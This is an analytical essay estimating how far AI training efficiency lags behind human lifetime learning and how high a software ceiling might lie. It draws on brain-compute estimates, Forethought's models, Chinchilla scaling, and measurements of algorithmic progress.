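The usual figure for human lifetime learning, 10^24 FLOP, is the product of two rough estimates. Many researchers put the brain's speed at about 10^15 FLOP/s, and becoming an expert takes about thirty years, or roughly 10^9 seconds.

The time is the more certain of the two factors. Counting only the years up to age 20 would lower the total by only a third, and so would leaving out sleep. The multiplication also assumes that learning adds little to the computation needed for thinking. Today's AI models use about three times as much computation to process a piece of text in training as in use. If the same were true of the brain, the total would roughly triple, to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

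The speed estimate could be off by far more. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the speed. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

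The range from 10^13 to 10^17 comes from counting signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so signals cross synapses about 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing gives the full range.

The allowance for each crossing accounts for half of that range, measured in orders of magnitude. In the simplest models of a neuron, a signal adds a number to a running total, which takes one FLOP. Imitating a crossing takes more if the timing of signals matters or if a neuron's branches do their own calculations. But fewer operations would be enough if the brain uses many noisy signals where a computer could use one precise number, as it may. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger. He adds that he did not choose the experts he spoke to as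 a representative sample, so they may have leaned towards low estimates.

The figure of 10^21 is close to a physical limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so by Landauer's limit it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, since a computer might need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases few bits.

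He also looked at parts of the brain that existing programs can roughly imitate, and scaled up the computation those programs use. The visual cortex gave weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not much too low. Some recent models of the retina suggested higher numbers, but he gave them even less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

All these methods estimate an amount of computation that would be enough for a task, but not the minimum, because the most efficient way to do the task may not resemble the brain's.

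### The gap between AI training and human learning

Forethought uses the lifetime figure to estimate how inefficient the first fully automated AI researcher will be. In what it calls a "very toy calculation", it assumes that training this system takes 10^28 FLOP and that the system then does as much work per FLOP as a human expert's brain. Dividing 10^28 by 10^24 gives 10,000, so the AI's training would be 4 OOMs less efficient than a human lifetime. Because both inputs are uncertain, Forethought widens this to between 2 and 6 OOMs.

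Carlsmith's range for brain speed alone is enough to produce that spread. A speed of 10^13 FLOP/s gives a lifetime total of 10^22 FLOP and a gap of 6 OOMs, while 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^26 FLOP and a gap of 2 OOMs. These gaps don't allow for error in the training figure, so the next table varies both brain speed and training compute.

| Training of the first automated researcher | Gap if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s | At 10^15 | At 10^17 |
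|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 10^28 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| 10^29 FLOP | 7 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

If the brain's work required 10^21 FLOP/s, a human lifetime would take 10^30 FLOP. An AI that needed only 10^28 FLOP would already learn more efficiently than people do, so the brain would not be evidence that AI learning could become more efficient still.

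The gap of 4 OOMs means that better software could produce the same expert with a ten-thousandth of the computation. Forethought instead treats the gap as room for greater ability with the same computation, which further assumes that ability keeps growing with more learning. A system that learned as efficiently as a person and trained with 10^28 FLOP would get the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of learning, or 300,000 years. Nobody has lived that long, so we do not know whether such a learner would keep improving or level off after a few centuries.

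Even if it levelled off, the saving in computation would be valuable. A developer could train 10,000 different specialists with the computation that one used to take. It could also retrain its AI researchers much more often, which would shorten each round of improvement.

### The training runs of 2026

Developers usually keep their training figures secret, but several estimates and one disclosure are public. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run it knew of. The table counts each human lifetime as 10^24 FLOP.

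| Model | Training computation | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.005 |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | about 500 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10^27 FLOP | almost 1,000 |

GPT-3.5 used more computation than the estimate for a human lifetime and was far less capable than an expert researcher. GPT-6 Astra used almost 1,000 lifetimes' worth, and OpenAI is still working towards an AI that can do a researcher's whole job. If the lifetime estimate of 10^24 is about right, OpenAI's software is therefore at least 3 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning at producing a researcher.

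Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the total includes the training that follows the main run. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest Claude models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

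These figures make 10^28 FLOP look possible but not inevitable. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's would come about 17 months later, close to OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated researcher. But if better algorithms let a developer build one with 10^26 FLOP, the central estimate of the gap to human learning is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Software progress would then have closed part of the gap before full automation, leaving less for automated researchers to close.

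Earlier projections of training compute were too high. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would use about 4,000 times as much as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, 5 orders of magnitude above human learning. GPT-6 Astra used about a hundredth of that compute.

### A brain beside an AI chip

When running a trained model, rather than training one, a single chip already comes close to the brain in arithmetic speed. The table compares the brain with two Nvidia chips, the H100 from 2022 and the newer B200, using Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit calculations.

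| | Human brain | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | about 10^15 FLOP/s | about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Memory | about 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse | 80 gigabytes | 180 gigabytes |
| Data read from memory per second | no separate memory | 3.35 terabytes | about 8 terabytes |

The chips fall short on memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 1,250 H100s, or about 560 B200s. It could take more, because describing a synapse may require more than one number. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich whose synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

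So the brain shows that a data centre could run an expert, if the other assumptions hold, but not that a single chip could. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 80 gigabytes per H100, its memory would hold 560 brains of 100 terabytes each, although it would have enough computing power for 700,000.

Software can partly avoid this shortage, because copies of an AI model can share one stored set of parameters. If 1,250 chips held a single brain-sized model, they would have enough arithmetic capacity to run about 1,250 copies of it at the brain's speed. This works only while the copies' parameters stay identical. Human experts' synapses change as they learn on the job, and copies that learned this way would each need separate storage.

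An expert may also need much less than 100 terabytes. Today's models already do some expert work, and a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take up only 1 terabyte.

Present models offer a rough check on Forethought's assumption that AI and brains do equal work per FLOP. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as an eight-hour day of research. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter, would need 10^17 FLOP to produce them. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP in eight hours, nearly 300 times as many. Even if the model uses ten times as much computation for reading as for writing, the brain still uses about 26 times as much in total.

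Present models cannot yet do everything an expert does in a day, so this comparison is not like for like. But if the first automated researcher needs as little computation to run as present models do, the gap of 4 OOMs is too large. A developer can use extra computation to train a small model so that it needs less to run later. Part of the 10^28 FLOP would then have gone towards making the model run on less computation than the brain does.

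### What the lifetime figure leaves out

The lifetime figure starts at birth, so it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolutionary search that produced the brain. A newborn inherits the results of that search, which makes human learning seem to take fewer resources than learning from nothing.

Leaving out evolution matters less for the ceiling than it may seem, because the ceiling depends on the best software that could exist, however long it takes to find. Forethought estimates that the human genome contains at most about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) of information about the brain's learning method. A data centre could easily store an equivalent, but researchers would have to find it first, so the omission makes the gap look easier to close than it is. The figures for AI training similarly leave out the experiments through which people developed the training method.

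The lifetime figure also counts only the people who succeed. If one student in a thousand becomes a leading researcher, and luck determines which one, then producing that researcher takes 1,000 lifetimes of learning, or 10^27 FLOP, which would reduce the gap from 4 OOMs to 1. If the student succeeds because of how their brain learns, software could copy that way of learning every time, and the gap would stay at 4 OOMs.

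### Little data and little computation

People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games of Go. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. But a learner can make up for having little data by doing more computation on each piece, so this gap doesn't measure how wasteful AI training is.

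Suppose a language model trains on 20 trillion tokens with 10^27 FLOP, or 5 × 10^13 FLOP per token. Forethought counts one piece of data per second for a person, or about 10^9 in 30 years, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second uses 10^15 FLOP on each piece. The model uses 20,000 times as much data as the person but only 1,000 times as much computation. Judging the room for improvement by the data would give 4.3 orders of magnitude, when the gap in computation is 3.

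Even the gap between how much data people and AI models learn from depends on how the data is counted. A person's eyes send the brain millions of bits every second, far more than a single token contains. Most of this visual data has nothing to do with AI research, though it may teach a child a good deal about how the world works.

Fixed hardware limits computation, so computation is the right basis for comparing AI with human learning. Learning from little data is still useful in itself, for example in a new field where examples are few or each requires an expensive experiment.

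### Doing the brain's work on chips

A count of FLOP also leaves out data movement. A brain stores information in the synapses that use it, whereas a chip has to fetch its parameters from memory. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory.

A program that closely imitated the brain would use such a chip inefficiently. Suppose it had to handle 10^14 synaptic signals a second, each requiring one FLOP and one byte read from memory. The arithmetic would take a tenth of one H100, but reading the memory would take 30. Because of such differences, people who compare chips for running models look at more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an index from November 2026 that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

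Time is another constraint. At 40% of its peak speed, a data centre with the computing power of 700,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and 10^28 in 14 months. But a person learns from one moment after another, and fitting 10^9 of them into an hour would leave less than four microseconds for each, hardly enough for distant chips to exchange a message. Developers avoid this limit by training on many texts at once, which differs from how people learn and may need more computation for the same result.

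Because of these two problems, existing chips may not be able to match human learning with 10^24 FLOP, even if the brain does. In that case, software could close less than 4 OOMs of the gap on those chips. A learning method designed for chips might avoid the problems, but the brain's existence doesn't prove that there is such a method.

### What the extra computation buys

A language model also learns much more than an expert does. It can answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, and no person could read even a thousandth of its training text in a lifetime. Some of the extra training computation therefore goes toward knowledge that no single human expert has.

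How much this shrinks the gap depends on the test. If the test covers every subject the model has learned, the model should be compared with the hundreds or thousands of specialists needed to match its knowledge, rather than with one human lifetime. Their combined learning would take 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. If the test covers only AI research, most of the extra knowledge is of little use and the gap stays close to its full size. A developer might then save computation by training a narrower model. Nobody knows how narrow it could be, because a model that has read only about AI might be worse at reasoning, and researchers sometimes borrow ideas from distant fields.

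## How far above human learning the ceiling might be

The ceiling is at least as high as human learning. We can only guess how much higher, because nobody has seen a learner better than the brain. In the most detailed attempt, Forethought's paper on the size of a software explosion, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ceiling 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning. They add the 2 to 6 OOMs between the first automated researcher and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16.

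### Seven sources of improvement

The upper estimate comes from seven ways to improve on a human lifetime of learning, with a guessed range for each.

| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Enough data for a learner of the brain's size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better data | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
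| Going beyond the differences between people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning rules | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| All seven multiplied | 7,290 to 9 × 10^13 | about 4–14 |

People who become AI researchers spend at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning, and probably much less, since they also study subjects like poetry and history. Eight hours out of 24 gives the factor of 3 for relevance. The data could also be better, because people learn faster from an outstanding teacher who has carefully prepared the material. AI systems could prepare even better material, including examples of superhuman work.

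Brains have physical constraints on how they learn. Signals cross a brain slowly, and it cannot use one stored weight in several places, as a transformer does. Each synapse adjusts only to what happens near it, while AI training adjusts every parameter according to the error of the whole network. But chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory. And evolution shaped the brain's hardware and software together, whereas a software explosion has to work with existing chips.

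Forethought treats a 30-point IQ difference between people as roughly equivalent to a doubling of lifetime computation. Combining all the most favourable mutations might add 100 points, equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the computation.

Better learning rules might exist because evolution searches blindly and can leave inefficient designs in place. Giraffes, for example, have a nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. The last factor is coordination. People share what they know slowly, through language, while copies of an AI could exchange their internal activity directly.

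### The brain's shortage of data

The shortage of data accounts for 5 of the 14 OOMs at the top of the range. This estimate rests on a rule that DeepMind published in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla. For a fixed amount of computation, the best models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of a 30-year education counts as one piece of data, a brain has 10^14 parameters but only 10^9 pieces of data. Under the rule, a network of that size should have two million times as much data.

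DeepMind's formula for a model's loss shows what the shortage costs:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the floor that no model can get below. The second term is the error from too small a network, and the third is from too little data. With the brain's figures, the second term is 0.007 and the third is 1.24, so nearly all the avoidable error comes from a lack of data.

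A far smaller network could do as well as the brain-sized one. With 250 million parameters and 8.4 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.56 and 0.68, which again add up to about 1.25. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the small network needs 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP and the brain-sized one needs 6 × 10^23. By this new calculation, the small network needs about 47,000 times less compute, a saving of 4.7 OOMs. Forethought reports 4.5 OOMs, using code written by Tamay Besiroglu.

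The result is hard to believe if taken literally. GPT-2 was trained with 5 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 400 times as much as the small network, and was still far less capable than a person. Either a formula fitted to language models doesn't describe brains, or people learn far more from a second of experience than a model learns from a token of text.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied both neuroscience and deep learning, counts the brain's data in bits instead. In *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, and that synapses can store up to about 10^15 bits. He thinks the match between the two figures is probably not a coincidence.

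Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, is also sceptical. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues that the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the Chinchilla rule to apply even approximately. He adds that people's skills often plateau, which would be odd if they were desperately short of data, and he doubts that the brain's memory is as large as the argument requires. The formula's result depends heavily on that size. If the brain were equivalent to 10^11 parameters instead of 10^14, the saving would be about 66-fold, or 1.8 OOMs.

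There is still a good reason to think brains get too little data. Animals die of other causes long before they could learn for thousands of years, so evolution could not have given them the ideal amount. A shortage of data would also help explain a puzzle that Byrnes describes. Raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. Byrnes thinks the explanation is partly right but doubts that it accounts for most of the difference.

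### Savings are not the same as gains

The Chinchilla calculation finds how much less computation a better-balanced learner would need to match a brain's performance. Forethought counts the result as room for greater capability rather than as a saving in computation, as it does with the gap up to human learning, because there are hard limits on how far computation can be reduced. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce one token.

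The same formula shows that the two quantities can differ considerably. If a developer uses the brain's full 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train a well-balanced network, with about 33 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, the avoidable error falls from 1.25 to 0.24. A brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 400 times as much experience to match that, or 12,000 years of learning. Measured by the brain's extra computation, the gain is 2.6 OOMs. If the brain could also grow in proportion to its experience, it would need 5.1 OOMs more computation to match the network.

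The same improvement is therefore worth 2.6, 4.7 or 5.1 OOMs, depending on how one measures it. An estimate of the distance to the ceiling needs to specify how the old software would use extra computation, and none of the seven ranges does.

### Whether the factors multiply

Some of the factors probably do multiply. In the Chinchilla formula, if each token becomes ten times as informative, the computation needed to reach a given loss falls exactly tenfold, whatever the size of the network.

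Other rows overlap. Local adjustment of synapses is listed among the physical constraints and better learning rules have a separate row, but a new rule might be better because it adjusts the whole network at once. Some people may learn faster than others because their brains use slightly better rules, in which case the row for human differences counts part of the same gain. Coordination is a different kind of improvement because it lets a team achieve more without any member learning more from a given amount of training.

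Today's models already have several of these advantages. They share weights, adjust all their parameters together and train on filtered data. If the lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP is about right, they still learn less efficiently than people. So those advantages may be worth less than the upper figures suggest, or other parts of current methods may be very wasteful.

Multiplying all the upper ends assumes that every factor turns out as large as it plausibly could. If instead the factors vary independently, and every value in each range, measured in OOMs, is equally likely, a new calculation gives a 90% chance that the total falls between about 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. However, the same people made all seven guesses. If they were consistently too cautious or too generous, their errors would add up instead of cancelling, and the wider range would be more realistic.

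Forethought narrows the range differently, from 4–14 orders of magnitude to 4–10, because it considers 14 extremely high and worries that some gains may be counted twice. This lowers the midpoint from 9 orders of magnitude to 7.

The figure of 10 OOMs is a judgement. The original paper gave the product of the upper ends as 12 OOMs and reduced it to 10. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a LessWrong comment that the product is actually 14. Davidson corrected the product but kept the 10, so the reduction grew from 2 OOMs to 4.

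### Objections from readers

Another commenter asked why better learning rules should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million. Known physical limits hardly restrict the number. Davidson replied that this factor covers all the improvements the other rows leave out, and that it is "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people about how learning might improve on the brain, collected their guesses about the size of each gain, and asked others to review the results.

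He agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in his simulations. But he argued that the list still counted as weak evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain, and they turned up several. He also thought a week of further research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

Finnveden argued for a wider range because he did not find 14 OOMs so extreme for the limits of arbitrarily powerful technology. He noted that the cost of a transistor fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas his seven factors start from the brain. For comparison, he estimated that computers could exceed the brain's energy efficiency by about 6 OOMs before reaching Landauer's limit.

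Finnveden also questioned the paper's main reason for caution, that no one has measured a gain in training efficiency much above 2 OOMs. That figure measures how much less computation developers now need to match GPT-2. It doesn't measure how much better a model they could now train with GPT-2's computation, and that kind of gain may have more room to grow. Davidson accepted that this weakened his case against a high upper end. He reran the simulations with the upper end raised from 10 to 16 OOMs above human learning, which made the most extreme outcomes more likely but hardly changed the chance of three years' progress in one year.

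### The case that brains are near the limit

Cannell thinks a brain is about as good as a conventional learning machine can be, given its power supply, size and amount of experience. On energy, he estimates that a synaptic operation has a precision of about eight bits and needs about 100,000 charged particles to overcome random noise. At the brain's low voltage, all its synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its wiring would need about as much again. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, so a machine of the same design could cut power use by only one or two orders of magnitude.

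Brain signals are also about a million times slower than a computer's, but Cannell regards this as a good use of limited power. For the same energy, a machine can read a large memory slowly or a small one quickly, and he argues that the large memory is better for learning. The brain also needs only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence to recognise a complex scene, since people do this in a tenth of a second to a second and each step takes about ten milliseconds.

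Cannell extends the argument to software in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that the brain's software is far below the best possible. Cannell points out that nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and that several distant lineages arrived at similar designs. AI researchers later arrived at neural networks too. The first layers of artificial networks trained on images even come to resemble the first stage of vision in the cortex. If a general method many orders of magnitude better existed, it would have to lie in a part of the design space that neither evolution nor AI research had reached, and it would have to run well on chips that engineers have optimised for neural networks.

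Cannell cites video games as a precedent for software reaching its limits quickly. Each new generation of hardware allowed new techniques, and programmers used up most of the possibilities within a few years. Even a very clever programmer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on a 1970s Atari console. Cannell adds that AI has progressed smoothly so far, and that each further year without a sudden leap makes it less likely that a vastly better method remains undiscovered.

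### Replies to Cannell

The energy argument concerns hardware. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that rewriting a program does not change the chip's thermodynamic efficiency, and that nobody had suggested it would. But a better program can reach the same result in far fewer operations, as merge sort does. Cannell acknowledges that *Brain Efficiency* does not directly address the efficiency of learned algorithms, and he accepts that brains are probably very inefficient at tasks that became important only recently, such as multiplying large numbers.

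AI research is one of those recent tasks. Evolution had almost no time to adapt brains to science, so even a brain that is excellent at seeing and moving may be poor at research for its size. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that a program can play superhuman chess with a network much smaller than an insect's brain. Christiano thought a mind no larger than a crow's could conceivably beat people at science if it were designed for it. Cannell replies that a small network can capture a board game completely because the game is a tiny world, while a large one does better in the real world. Nobody knows whether research is more like chess or ordinary life in this respect.

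Another critic objected that Cannell never gives a complete argument about general reasoning. His evidence on software comes mainly from vision, which evolution has refined for far longer than abstract thought, and from the success of deep learning.

The agreement between evolution and AI researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers borrowed the idea of neural networks from biology rather than finding it independently. And a learner can improve greatly while remaining a neural network. The LSTM and the transformer are both neural networks, but Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred at the scale of recent training runs.

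Cannell mainly argues against a leap of many orders of magnitude within hours or days. Smooth progress is good evidence against such a leap, but it gives little evidence of how high the ceiling is, because software could improve a great deal in small steps. Cannell himself expects some further improvement.

Even if Cannell is entirely right about brains, AI software could improve until it learns as well as they do. He estimates that training a human-level AI on graphics chips should take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, allowing for the chips' slow memory. GPT-6 Astra used almost 10^27 FLOP but cannot fully replace a researcher. On Cannell's figures, software therefore has at least 1 to 3 orders of magnitude of improvement left.

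### How little hardware a brain-like AI might need

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming computer from early 2023, with an RTX 4090 graphics card, could run a human-level AI at human speed once developers have had about three years to refine the AI. By "human-level" he means able to do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could.

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of synaptic signals, which he trims to between 10^13 and 10^14 a second, and allows one FLOP for each. He would reduce the result further, perhaps a hundredfold, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly instead of imitating its neurons. He does not derive the hundredfold figure, but illustrates the idea with emulators, programs that let one computer behave like another. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly took a computer a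 thousand times as fast, but looser emulators played the same games on 25-megahertz machines. The RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which he considers ample.

Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first put an adult's stored knowledge at no more than about 10 gigabytes, which the card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the figure to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. That would not fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his original probability. Cannell expects meeting the memory requirement to take about 1,000 cards.

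If Byrnes is right, human learning takes less compute than usually estimated. A brain equivalent to 10^14 FLOP/s would perform 10^23 FLOP in 30 years. A training run of 10^28 FLOP would then be 5 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 4. With the hundredfold reduction as well, the gap would be 7 orders of magnitude.

However, Byrnes does not think the brain's method can be improved much. Leaving out functions such as smell might save a factor of two, and when he reads proposals for a better design of intelligence, he usually concludes that brains already work that way or do something better. He expects larger gains from fitting the method to science and to silicon chips, but does not estimate their size. On this view, AI software could still improve a great deal even if the best possible learner is not much better than a brain.

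### Published distances compared

The estimates start from different systems and measure different things. The last row is a new calculation from Cannell's figures.

| Source | Starting point | What improves | Distance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-6, assumed to need 10^29 FLOP | Training efficiency | 9–17 OOMs, midpoint 13 | 5 OOMs to human learning, then 4–12 beyond |
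| Forethought, August 2025 | First automated AI researcher, at about 10^28 FLOP | Capability for the same training compute | 6–16 OOMs, midpoint 11 | 2–6 OOMs to human learning, then 4–10 beyond |
| *GATE*, 2025 | Software at the start of 2025 | Effective compute per FLOP, within current deep learning | 1.7–8 OOMs, default 4 | Image recognition, the brain and past progress |
| *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* | GPT-6 Astra, at almost 10^27 FLOP | Training efficiency | 1–3 OOMs | Brain taken as near the limit |

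The midpoint fell from 13 to 11 OOMs between February and August 2025. One OOM of the drop came from assuming a smaller training run at the start, and the other came from lowering the top of the range above human learning from 12 to 10 OOMs. Neither change was based on new evidence about the ceiling. The two estimates are also not independent, because the February note took its range of 4 to 12 OOMs from an early version of the August paper.

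*GATE*'s default of 4 OOMs reflects how much algorithms had already improved, and its other two arguments give larger numbers but are weaker than they appear. The image-recognition argument uses a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that relates the number of parameters a network needs to the number of examples it has to fit. The calculation uses only 1,000 examples, one for each ImageNet category, but ImageNet has about a million training images. Using a million in the same formula raises the minimum training run from 10^11 to about 10^17 FLOP, which leaves 4.6 OOMs instead of 10.

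The brain argument's figure of 12 OOMs is the gap between the 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime and the 10^36 FLOP that Davidson earlier estimated it would take to train a human-level AI. That estimate is a billion times the computation in GPT-6 Astra's training run. If a run of 10^28 FLOP is enough, the gap is 4 OOMs. Both figures measure how far software would have to improve to match the efficiency of human learning, so they don't show how much better than a brain it could become.

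The lifetime figure in *GATE* comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain to forecast AI progress. The two Forethought estimates use the same 10^24 FLOP, so an error in that number would shift all three comparisons with the brain in the same direction.

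## What measured progress says about the room left

Estimates of the ceiling depend largely on guesses about how much better than a brain a learner could be. Past progress offers another way to look for the ceiling, because software should improve more slowly as it approaches its limit. Older kinds of software are a useful test of this idea because some have already reached a limit.

### How older software matured

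In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 algorithm families through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family contains all the known algorithms for one problem, such as sorting. About half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved so much that people could use them in radically new ways. For problems of moderate size, 30% to 43% of the families gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

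Progress on some of the fastest-improving problems stopped abruptly. Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*, from the same research, gives the example of the maximum subarray problem, where algorithms improved far faster than hardware. The problem is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Adding up every possible stretch takes on the order of n^3 steps for a list of n numbers. In the late 1970s researchers cut this to n^2 and then to n log n, before the statistician Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list once. For a million numbers, the total gain was about 12 OOMs. No later method can have a slower-growing number of steps, because a program has to read every number. Someone measuring progress just before Kadane's discovery would have seen enormous gains, even though the only step left was worth a factor of about 20.

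According to Thompson's keynote talk *Algorithm Improvement* (2022), nearly two-thirds of algorithm problems already have an asymptotically optimal algorithm, meaning that no other method's running time can grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. Algorithm Wiki's *Historical Origins* reports that 34% of existing algorithm families improved in the 1970s and that smaller shares did in later decades, possibly because some algorithms were already optimal.

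But a long stall doesn't show that software has reached its limit. The exponent for matrix multiplication fell only from 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and the summer of 2026, which looked like the limit until OpenAI reached the actual limit of 2.25.

Gains in programs that combine many methods have tended to slow gradually. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, estimated that linear programming software became about 3,300 times faster on the same machine between 1988 and 2004, or 66% a year. Thorsten Koch and colleagues found only a ninefold gain between about 2001 and 2020, or 12% a year. The two studies used different test problems, and Koch's average leaves out problems that the old programs could not solve at all, so the true slowdown was probably smaller. Chess programs have also kept improving for decades. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that the latest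 version of Stockfish, running on a 1994 desktop computer, could play as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion in 1997.

AI training software resembles a solver more than a single algorithm, so its returns will more likely decline gradually than stop suddenly. But the older records may overstate how much a developer with fixed hardware can improve its software. Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but that most are hard to explore on limited computers. If so, solvers and chess programs improved for so long partly because researchers kept getting faster machines to test ideas on.

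### AI training at a fixed amount of computation

The standard historical rate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024). They analysed more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The figure counts operations rather than dollars, so it excludes cheaper hardware, but it includes gains that appeared only because training runs were growing.

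Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists several later estimates whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes the training that follows the main run, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At tenfold a year, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be roughly a millionfold. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how new algorithms alone could explain that, since the two designs do not look very different. It credits much of the gain to better data and the growing scale of training.

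Controlled experiments give lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a typical public training recipe and text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

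*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) reached a similar figure from a single example. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, a small program called nanochat trained a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware supplied a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and software better fitted to the chips 2.5. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, also 1.9-fold a year. His split is only a plausibility check, and both results concern models about as capable as GPT-2. Still, they suggest that software improves more slowly at a small, fixed scale than the headline estimates imply.

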